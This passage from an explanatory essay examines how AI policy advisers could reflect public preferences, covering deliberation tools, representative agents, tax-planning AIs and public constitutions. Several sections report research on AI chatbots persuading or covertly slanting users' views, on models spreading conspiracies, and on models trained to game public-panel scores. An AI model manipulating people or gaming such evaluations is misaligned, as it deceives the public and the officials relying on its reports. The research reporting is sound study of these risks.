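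| Sample | People | Share claiming benefits | Extra wrongful rejections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, representative | 987 | 20% | 2.4 percentage points for a decision one week faster |
| UK, balanced | 1,462 | 48% | 5 points for a decision one week faster |
| US, balanced | 800 | 50% | 0.2 points for each 1% cut in waiting time |

All three samples accepted about 0.2 points more error for each 1% cut in the wait. The British seem twice as tolerant of errors as the Americans per week saved because a week was 25% of the usual four-week wait in the British questions and 12.5% of the usual eight-week wait in the American ones.

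These averages combine two groups with different preferences, people who claim benefits and people who don't. In the first two samples, participants rated each trade from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Claimants gave lower ratings for every combination of speed and accuracy, though the average gap was modest, at 5.9 points in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. In the third sample, where people chose between two AI systems, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as other people did.

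The other participants guessed how a member of the opposite group would answer. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide by 6.4 points in the first American sample and by 4.2 points in Britain, where Dong and colleagues paid a small bonus for accurate guesses. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the United States, but their error in Britain was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Knowing a claimant or having claimed another benefit didn't noticeably improve non-claimants' guesses.

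In the third sample, claimants judged fairly well how much speed mattered to non-claimants but badly underestimated how much accuracy mattered to them. The evidence that claimants understand non-claimants is therefore mixed, whereas non-claimants misjudged claimants in all three samples.

If claimants are 20% of the public and rate the AI 5.9 points lower than non-claimants do, the national average is 1.2 points below the non-claimants' rating and 4.7 points above the claimants'. An adviser that followed the average would mostly be following people who face no risk of a wrongful rejection. Asking non-claimants to consider the claimants' view wouldn't fix this, because they overestimated how willing claimants were to accept the AI.

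An adviser should therefore report separately what the people directly affected want, and give their preferences extra weight where they would bear most of the harm, though the study can't show how much. Taxpayers have a fair claim to decide what the system may cost, but a much weaker one to decide how many wrongful rejections claimants should put up with. For the night closure, the council would need separate results for the neighbours, the night drivers and the rest of the city.

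### Whether people accept AI as an adviser

Experiments find a clear difference in how people view AI that advises and AI that decides. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an experiment in which 572 people each judged one of three arrangements: EU politicians deciding alone, an AI system deciding alone, or the two working together. People thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say, but they rated the combined arrangement just as highly as politicians alone for the quality of the process and its results. They tended to see AI that decided alone as illegitimate.

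Haesevoets and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with British participants in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* People wanted AI to carry considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise rather than decide. They thought AI could improve the results of decisions more than it could improve the public's say in them or the way officials reached them.

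Better performance may not be enough to overcome this reluctance. Dong and colleagues asked their British sample about an AI that was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants. The average rating was 45.4, slightly on the side of the public servants. Telling people that claimants could appeal to a human had no clear effect on ratings. People who disliked a particular trade-off between speed and accuracy also tended to say they would trust a government less for adopting it.

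All these answers are about imagined systems, and people who approve of AI advice probably picture politicians weighing it carefully. Boston's algorithm formally only advised the School Committee, which voted on the policy. Parents still blamed the computer, and Karp saw the announcement as a "fait accompli". In a more realistic experiment, researchers would tell people how often officials reject the system's recommendations, then ask whether they still consider it an adviser.

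## What people want after hearing the evidence

The people in those experiments answered on the spot, and so did the residents who told a pollster they opposed the night closure. The council might get a different answer if it first showed residents the noise evidence, let them question the night-shift nurses and gave them time to argue with each other. A considered preference is what people say they want after a process like this.

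### Considered and idealised preferences

The question can be exactly the same as in the poll. Only the preparation differs, and it can range from one evening in a library to several weekends with expert witnesses. Some residents will give the same answer as before, but they will now know the real journey time.

A considered preference also differs from what people would want if they were ideally informed. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Nobody has ever stated such a preference, so someone has to infer it. Suppose a model concludes that a resident would support the road closure if she were ideally informed, but she reads its reasoning and still objects. A defender of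 the model could reply that she isn't informed enough yet. With a considered preference, she has the final say on what she wants. Yudkowsky had in mind a machine far more capable than any policy adviser, but a council deciding on a road closure can ask residents directly.

Considered preferences seem a fair compromise between the adviser's estimate and the poll. Residents hear the wellbeing evidence, then decide how much it matters. This should reduce misprediction without overriding anyone's wish to be free to drive at night. It also lets a resident who fears an empty street tell the council what the satisfaction score leaves out. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which people who took part in such discussions learned more facts, moved towards moderate views and became more willing to accept outcomes they hadn't wanted.

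But only the people who take part form considered preferences. If 100 residents chosen by lot come to favour the closure while 60% of the city still opposes it, the council has two conflicting answers from the public. The 100 know more, but nobody elected them and the other residents had no say. Their change of mind gives the council a good reason to show the other residents the same evidence, but a weaker reason to act as if those residents had already seen it.

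### The Habermas Machine

One of the most thoroughly tested AI tools for group discussion is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used it with small groups, typically of five people, who never spoke to each other directly. It works like this:

1. Each member spends five minutes writing a private opinion on the question.
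2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts that the group will see.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The machine drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those too.

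At the end, the members choose between the first winner and the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to a simulated election, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that they did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed. The machine could also treat people unequally in these steps. If the second model misreads residents who write in broken English, the group may never see the drafts those residents would have liked, though the residents can still criticise the winning draft.

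The result from a machine that finds common ground also depends on the voting rule somebody chose for it. One suitable rule, the Schulze method, compares every pair of options. If each of three options beats one of the others and loses to the other, the method disregards the narrowest win. In the earlier example with the closure, the new surface and no change, the narrowest win was no change over the closure, by 60–40. The closure therefore comes first, although 60% of residents would rather leave the road as it is.

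Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the UK. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with some training and a bonus offered for popular statements. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The margin is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who worked without the round of criticism. That round helps, since members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time.

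The groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight points on average, which would turn a 60–40 split into 64–36. In groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, the lead didn't change. Mediation probably caused the shift, regardless of who mediated, because opinions converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

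The machine did not simply side with the majority either. Minorities held 29% of the opinions on average, and the machine gave their views a weight of 29% in its first statements and 36% after the criticisms. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, however. If every resident believes the detour takes 40 minutes, the group statement will probably repeat that figure. The system gives people the discussion they need to form a considered preference, but someone else has to provide the evidence.

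### How far opinions moved in one assembly

In April and May 2023, Tessler and colleagues used the machine to run a virtual citizens' assembly. They recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The participants discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions of an hour each. On five of them, opinion shifted in a consistent direction:

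| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the shifts on prisons and asylum. Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the increase could be due to chance.

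Shifts of 5 to 15 points are large enough to matter in a close decision. On asylum and national pride, support went from under half to over half, although a figure of 51% from 200 people doesn't prove that a majority of the country agrees. A 15-point drop would take opposition to the night closure from 60% to 45%. The shifts went both left and right, which is mildly reassuring about political bias in the machine. Tessler and colleagues found no clear link between the political lean of its statements and the direction in which groups moved.

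The assembly left out the experts and fact-finding that normally come first, so these shifts came from people exchanging opinions without learning much new about prisons or asylum. Evidence might have moved them further or in another direction. Participants gave their second ratings straight after the discussions, so the figures don't measure whether the changes lasted.

### From 200 people to a whole city

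Traditional citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members. Enríquez and colleagues think AI could open this kind of discussion to far more people, because it can prompt each participant to reflect, sort thousands of comments and keep the exchange civil at little extra cost per person. They would use AI to make information easier to reach but not to speed up the thinking, since people change their minds by slowly working through the issues themselves.

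*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* sketches how the Habermas Machine could handle 1,000 residents, split into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for all ten clusters. Residents could check the statement at every level and see where their point dropped out. Nobody has shown that this works, and the essay warns that statements meant to please very large groups could be short and bland.

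Micah Weinberg of the Carnegie Endowment thinks AI tools for public deliberation are ready but governments aren't ready to use them. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that AI-based analysis helped Fort Collins, Colorado, work through more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. But few public bodies have staff who can audit such tools, and no international standard exists for them. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether AI summaries keep rare and dissenting views as well as human analysts do, and wants any tool that fails to be barred from public use.

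Agreement may also be the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may work against deliberation, and that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. The machine's defenders can answer that a group statement needn't hide disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests statements that record both what the group agrees on and what still divides it. The council would learn more from "we all want less noise, but we disagree about who should take the detour" than from a statement that includes only what everyone accepts.

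### Agents that deliberate for absent people

Even with AI mediation, residents have to turn up, read and write. Two projects in 2026 tried to remove that requirement by sending an AI agent in each resident's place.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and joins discussions while the user is away. The user can correct anything the agent writes. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from their general notes resembled each other more than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649, though only 33 opinions came from topic interviews). In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The agents seem to have been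 repeating their model's usual view of the topic, so their opinions are closer to predictions of what users want, made without asking them, than to users' considered preferences.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026), by a group mostly from Google DeepMind, proposes something similar for AI safety policy. An agent would interview each person about the topic and then argue on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents, while a neutral model redrafts the policy. People could then have a voice in more decisions than they have time for, and in decisions that depend on information a company or government won't release to the public.

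To test the idea, 746 Americans helped divide a budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Each person tried three methods on different topics: joining a discussion with four AI agents playing invented people, sending an agent to such a discussion, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

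Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from one questionnaire, and the same calculation gives about 58% and 40% on the study's other two measures of satisfaction. Everyone else in the discussions was an AI, so the test didn't measure how people would feel about agents that replaced a meeting with their neighbours.

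People's own views also changed less when an agent attended in their place. Their preferred budget shifted by an average of 13.9 points, compared with 15.4 when they took part. The difference is small, but a resident who wasn't there can't be persuaded by the nurse's story, and her agent has no authority to change her position for her.

Agents could also give more influence to residents who know how to instruct them or who pay for a better model. In 5,947 simulated discussions, an agent pulled the budget further towards its person's wishes when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. The choice of model also made a difference. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

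In an earlier stage of the project, the agents agreed at the first opportunity when they only had to write a policy statement, and the simulated people they represented were easily satisfied. Lasting disagreement appeared once the agents had to divide a fixed budget. Agreement on a general statement can hide disagreement over specific choices, which is a problem for the Habermas Machine too. Residents might all endorse "quieter nights and fair access" and still be split on whether to close the road, so the council should ask them about the closure itself.

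### The case for keeping AI out of the decision

Lazar, who argued that governments owe citizens an explanation of how they use power, also objects to some of these uses. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) sort the proposals by what the language model does: summarise opinions, combine them, represent individuals or help them discuss issues. They argue that parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, so people lose something when a model performs those parts for them, even if the results are better. They also think that where people are unequal and deeply divided, they need a fair and transparent procedure for settling their differences, which a model's output can't replace. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions but welcome them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

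This argument still leaves room for some uses of AI. Enríquez and colleagues cite it with approval and want AI only to support discussion. Whether it rules out the Habermas Machine depends on how councillors use the machine's statement. They could read it before they vote, as one more contribution to the debate. The argument does count against adopting the statement as the decision, because a model's predictions of residents' rankings would then have helped to determine the law. Agents that settle a budget among themselves are harder to defend, because the people they represent take no part in the deliberation.

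The line is sensible, but it doesn't protect the debate before the vote, when a model could change the result by talking to voters even if it never handles a ballot.

### An adviser that briefs the people it consults

Suppose the council's adviser recommends the closure, explains the evidence to residents in a chat window, and then asks what they think. If many change their minds, they may have learned something, or the adviser may have talked them into it.

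In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound, but hard to apply during a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that people mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied.

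In their experiments, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. After talking to the AI, 48% of those who had opposed the policy supported it. If the adviser were as persuasive with the 60% who oppose the night closure, opposition would fall to about 31%, and the council could say that informed residents supported the closure.

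Most of that support might not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the residents' change of mind faded by the same proportion, opposition would return to about 56% within the year.

The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human writer, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. An adviser that briefs the public could therefore keep its answers short, which would also give residents a chance to check them.

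These systems were instructed to persuade, and a council's adviser presumably wouldn't be. The more likely danger is a bias that residents don't notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of bias in a study of 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that AI's persuasive power has carried over from studies to the real world.

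That is good news about everyday chatbots, but in a consultation the council would be inviting residents to discuss one policy with an AI. This is much more like the conversation that moved people 21 points than the eight weeks that moved them 1 point. A slanted briefing would also add an undisclosed bias to that focused discussion, and the experiment didn't test the two together.

Some safeguards have evidence behind them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could both raise and lower belief, and people trusted AI more after the misleading conversations. Telling the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced how much it could mislead people. In the night closure case, that instruction would stop the model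 from inventing statistics, but it wouldn't prevent a one-sided briefing with ten true facts about sleep and one about the nurses.

Disclosure also helps. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some people saw a card before the chat that showed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its exact instructions. The card made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 policy issues in the study, while a simpler label had little effect. The council could show residents the adviser's instructions in the same way. But if the lean comes from the model's defaults, as it probably did in Fulay's experiment, the instructions will look neutral.

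The council could check whether the adviser's account leans to one side by randomly assigning half the participants to use the adviser and the other half to read a printed briefing that supporters and opponents of the closure had agreed on. If the two groups reached clearly different views, the council would need to examine the adviser's account. Without such a check, residents' agreement adds little support for the adviser's recommendation, because they may just be repeating its estimate.

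## Letting the public choose what the adviser aims at

Consulting residents about every road takes time, and each consultation gives the adviser another chance to sway them. The council could instead ask residents what the adviser should aim at, then let the adviser apply their answer to many decisions. Residents might decide, for example, how heavily a lost point of life satisfaction should count against a gained one. In the earlier calculation for 10,000 people, the adviser would still recommend the closure if residents chose to count losses double, but not if they chose fivefold.

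In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) proposes a similar division of work for AI policy, where the public sets values and priorities and experts work out how to put them into practice. People who choose a general rule before they know which road it will affect have less reason to shape it in their own favour. But they may also accept a rule without realising what they will lose under it. A resident might agree that everyone's points should count equally, then object when the council follows that rule and closes her route home. The council should therefore show residents worked cases before they choose.

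### A tax planner with its designers' goal

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained an AI planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Four or ten workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money, and some workers earned more per house than others. The planner set a tax rate for each income band, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the planner both learned by trial and error. When taxes changed, the workers changed how they earned money, and high earners learned to move income between years to pay less tax.

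The planner needed a score to maximise. Economists call this a social welfare function, a formula that combines many people's wellbeing into one number for ranking policies. The designers tried two. One averaged the workers' wellbeing, which rose with money and fell with work, and gave more weight to people on low incomes. The other multiplied equality by productivity. With four workers, the AI's taxes scored over 8% higher on the weighted average than those from the Saez formula, the best-known tax method in economic theory, and over 12% higher on equality times productivity.

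The choice of score also changed which of the ordinary tax systems looked better. The Saez taxes always beat a simplified version of US federal income tax on the weighted average, but the federal system often scored higher on equality times productivity. An earlier version of the paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported that the AI's taxes raised equality by 47% and cut productivity by 11% compared with no taxes. Equality times productivity was therefore about 31% higher than with no taxes (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31), but a government that cared only about productivity would count the same taxes as an 11% loss.

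Zheng and colleagues warn that their results are not ready for real policy. Voters might well agree, since the original planner set tax rates above 50% at every income level and as high as 80% for people on lower incomes, as Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep mechanism design*. *TaxAgent* (2025) later used a language model as the planner and achieved a better social outcome than the Saez formula, but again the researchers defined what counted as better.

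### A rule that learned from votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI system to win votes. They did not write a formula for a good outcome.

People played an investment game in groups of four for real money. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player chose how many coins to keep and how many to put into a shared fund, which then grew by 60%. A rule divided the fund among the players. If the rule was equal shares, each coin contributed grew to 1.6 coins and gave each player 0.4. A player therefore did better by keeping her coins, although the group gained 0.6 coins from each coin contributed.

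The researchers compared three simple rules. Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 4 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it like this:

| Rule | Richest player gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
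| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, contributions fell from round to round as people learned to rely on what others contributed. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but preserved the inequality they started with. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the richest did not.

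Koster and colleagues then searched for a more popular rule in four steps:

1. They trained neural networks to imitate the way earlier participants had played.
2. They gave these virtual players votes. Pilot studies had shown that people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to the coins they received, so the virtual players voted on that basis.
3. An AI system adjusted its own rule, over 10,000 updates, to win as many virtual votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other simple rules in simulation.
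4. New participants played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use in a final set of paid rounds. The researchers used data from such games to improve the virtual players, and repeated the process.

In step 2, the probability that a virtual player voted for rule A over rule B was

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B))).

R is the sum, over ten rounds, of the player's payout divided by her coins. If rule A paid her one extra round's worth of coins over the whole game, she would vote for it about 80% of the time.

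The resulting rule was close to liberal egalitarian. It paid people mainly for the fraction of their coins they contributed, so someone who gave all of her 4 coins did about as well as someone who gave all 10. But it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It therefore combined help for people who started with less, which is popular on the left, with a harsh penalty for free riders, which is more popular on the right.

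| Rival | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% |
| Rule trained on simulated self-interested players | 57% |
| Human referees | 62% |

The human referees were 61 former players who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for every vote they won. They gave the poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. The rule trained on self-interested players made the opposite mistake, paying out mostly to the three poorer players. The richest player stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less, so imitating real people in step 1 improved the result. The AI's narrowest win was over the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, it won 47% of that vote, too close to half to show a preference either way.

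### Why the votes don't settle what is fair

These votes are better evidence of what people want than most polls. The players' votes affected what they earned next, and they had experienced both rules before they chose, as Stockholm's residents had experienced the congestion charge. The options also had a clear order. Koster and colleagues report in their preprint that simulated contests between the simple rules produced no circles like Ana, Ben and Cara's.

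But people voted largely according to what they had received, so the winning rule may have been popular because it suited the majority. In the unequal games, the three poorer players outnumbered the richest, so the system could win more votes by helping them. If three players had instead had 10 coins and the fourth had 2, helping the fourth would have won the system few votes. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest building protection for minorities into the system's goal. Somebody would have to decide how strong that protection should be, and votes from the same majority couldn't settle that fairly.

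The researchers also chose the game, the players and majority rule. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a follow-up that removed one of the researchers' choices by starting from a random rule instead of competing against rules that researchers had devised. After about seven rounds of collecting votes and retraining, it produced a rule that beat strong human designs. The other choices remained. People who know their votes are training a system may also vote strategically.

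A road closure also differs from the game. The players' payouts were in money, which is easy to count, and nobody outside the group of four could gain or lose. The players never discussed what would be fair. Tacchetti and colleagues say that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or leadership. Koster and colleagues see their method as a way to design policies for elected representatives to consider, and reject the idea that it supports "AI government". A council could use it this way to find a permit scheme that both drivers and neighbours might vote for, and then ask them whether they support it.

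### Fair procedures instead of one true theory

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that designers should not work out what is truly good and build that into the adviser, even if neither their own formula nor a majority vote is enough. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares several things an AI system could follow, including people's preferences and their wellbeing. Wellbeing has an advantage because people sometimes want things that harm them or others, and most people agree on its core elements, such as health and security. But wellbeing alone can't determine how to trade one person's interests against another's or whether future people count. It also can't account for why it can be wrong to punish an innocent person even if that would benefit everyone else.

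Gabriel thinks AI should follow moral principles, and asks how to choose them. Even a designer who had found the true moral theory couldn't prove it to everyone, because reasonable people disagree about values and evidence alone won't make them agree. If she built it into a powerful system anyway, she would impose her beliefs on people who reject them. Gabriel concludes that designers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, and suggests three ways to find them.

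One option is to use principles, such as human rights, that people already agree on for different reasons. For the night closure, these might guarantee that ambulances can get through, but they would leave most of the decision open.

Another is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society, which the philosopher John Rawls called choosing behind a "veil of ignorance". Someone equally likely to be any of the 10,000 people has a 40% chance of gaining 0.3 points from the closure and a 60% chance of losing 0.05. Her expected gain is 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09 points, so on those figures she would choose the closure. Someone who cared most about the worst off would probably choose it too, if the neighbours are losing sleep.

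The third way is for people to discuss and vote. If everyone voted according to their own gains and losses, the drivers would outvote the neighbours and keep the road open.

Two fair procedures can therefore give opposite answers, and somebody has to choose between them. Gabriel acknowledges that people must agree how to vote before they can vote on principles, but he thinks the two approaches can work together. The council could use the veil to help residents think about the drivers and the neighbours, then hold a vote. That order seems right because the veil is a thought experiment that someone conducts on residents' behalf, while a vote shows that real people have endorsed the result.

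He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices. This is a good reason to give any publicly chosen aims an expiry date.

### Preferences as evidence of values

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating preferences as the target at all. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, often for a particular context, so a preference is useful evidence of what someone cares about, but satisfying it is not the goal. If a resident opposes the closure because of the night-shift nurses, an adviser that records only "opposed" loses her reason, which is the more useful part of her answer.

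Adding up preferences makes this worse, because answers to different questions can look alike. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories, and most saying yes. Those answers are decent evidence of what people would enjoy, but they aren't judgments that copying is right, and they don't account for the writers. A fairer procedure might give the copyright holders a veto.

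Developers who pool people's preferences to train chatbots are already using a voting rule, perhaps without noticing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that, with many raters, pooling their ratings is equivalent to the Borda count, the points system under which the new road surface won in the earlier example.

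They want AI systems to meet standards that suit each system's role and that the people affected have negotiated, rather than to follow preferences. They say a good assistant admits what it doesn't know and doesn't pretend to know which of two hard-to-compare options is better. An adviser that followed this standard would tell the council how the closure affects sleep and how it affects the freedom to drive, without combining them into one score.

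This suits an adviser better than a decision-maker, who has to choose something. It also makes the public's job easier, because drivers and neighbours who can't agree on how much an hour's sleep is worth might still agree that the adviser must list a lorry ban and report who loses. But if the council wants a recommendation, somebody must still set the weights. Where people can't agree on standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept standards that those people would agree to after bargaining. Somebody then has to guess the outcome of a negotiation that never happened, which brings back the problems of predicted preferences.

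### What AI companies have done with public input

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, made the fullest attempt to let the public write a model's principles. Anthropic trains its models with a "constitution", a written list of principles for judging the model's answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. On a platform called Polis, participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and added their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, leaving 275 statements.

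Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. Suppose one group contains two-thirds of the participants, and 95% of that group agrees with a statement but only 40% of the other group does. About 77% of all participants agree with the statement, but it scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at about 0.72.

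About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. It didn't lean further left or right, but its answers matched those of every political group slightly less well, probably because it declined to give opinions more often.

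*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the openness of written principles but points out that this process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' scores protects minorities better than a simple count would. But it protects only groups that the software finds, so benefit claimants spread across both groups would have no special protection.

A bigger problem for a policy adviser is that the scoring selects statements that nearly everyone accepts. Most participants agreed about how a chatbot should behave, but an adviser needs guidance on the disputed questions that this process filters out, such as how much a driver's loss should count against a neighbour's gain. Huang and colleagues also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, and they say that this will need much more human input. If one principle favours quiet and another favours freedom of movement,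 the model, rather than the public, would decide how to weigh them.

In 2025, OpenAI instead asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to contested questions. Ranking concrete answers forces people to make trade-offs that they can avoid when they endorse a list of agreeable principles. OpenAI then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't, but the company itself decided which disagreements to act on.

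Neither exercise has given the public control. Frazier and Reddie wrote in July 2026 that a few engineers at a handful of companies still shape a model's character through an informal, changing process. No law requires the companies to disclose how they make these choices. Rose suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could oversee companies as well as offer them input. A government that buys an adviser can set its aims for the government's own use without waiting for such a council.

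### Scoring models against public panels

Frazier and Reddie want the US government to measure a model's "public reasoning fidelity", or how closely its reasoning matches the public's, before buying the model. For each area of government, such as policing or the courts, a committee of experts and members of the public would write hypothetical cases, keep them sealed, and prepare the facts and competing arguments. A panel chosen by lot would study this material and decide each case, giving its reasons. The models would then get the same material, and the committee would compare the models' decisions and reasons with the panel's.

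The reasons matter because a model can reach the same decision as a panel on very different grounds. Suppose a panel opposes the night closure for the sake of the nurses, and a model opposes it because drivers lose money. If the plan were changed to give nurses permits, the model would still oppose it, which would be the wrong advice. But it is hard to judge whether two sets of reasons match, and the proposal gives no formula for doing so.

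A new Commission on Public AI Use would run the process, with safeguards that Frazier and Reddie borrow from the US Sentencing Commission. No party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats, and members would serve staggered six-year terms. The panels should mirror the people a system affects, so a panel for immigration cases would reflect the communities that appear before immigration courts. Choosing panels this way is a strength, because people who don't claim benefits badly misjudged those who do.

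Frazier and Reddie raise serious objections to their own idea. The score rewards similarity to the panel, so a model that reasoned better than the panel would lose marks. The factual record should correct simple mistakes, such as a belief that the detour takes 40 minutes, but it wouldn't correct poor judgment. In technical fields, the panel may also adopt the committee's framing, in which case a score on bank regulation would measure how closely a model agrees with the committee.

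Companies would also train their models to score well. Sealed cases stop models from memorising answers, but companies may be able to raise scores without seeing the cases. Mazeika and colleagues brought a model closer to their simulated citizens' assembly even on questions it had not seen in training. A company could do the same with its own panels. The resulting model might share the public's priorities or might only have learned to repeat popular opinions, and it would be hard to tell which from the score.

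On some issues, the public has no single view. If half a panel wants the road closed every night and half wants it always open, a model that recommends closing it every other night matches the panel's average but satisfies almost nobody. On subjects such as abortion and guns, Frazier and Reddie would drop the comparison with an average and test whether a model can present each side's reasoning fairly. They are right to do so, and the change should also apply to less famous controversies. An adviser on the night closure could report what it would recommend under the neighbours' priorities and under the drivers', and leave the council to choose.

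The objections apply most strongly to the part of the plan that gives high-scoring models a significant advantage in government purchasing. Elsewhere Frazier and Reddie say more modestly that officials should know where a model departs from the public, and may decide that the departure is justified. Officials would then question a low score, but the company wouldn't automatically lose the contract, so companies would have less reason to copy popular errors. But even a perfect match with the public's reasoning wouldn't show that the adviser had estimated the gain in sleep correctly. To check that, the council would have to compare the adviser's past forecasts with what happened.

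## Conditions for weighing the two

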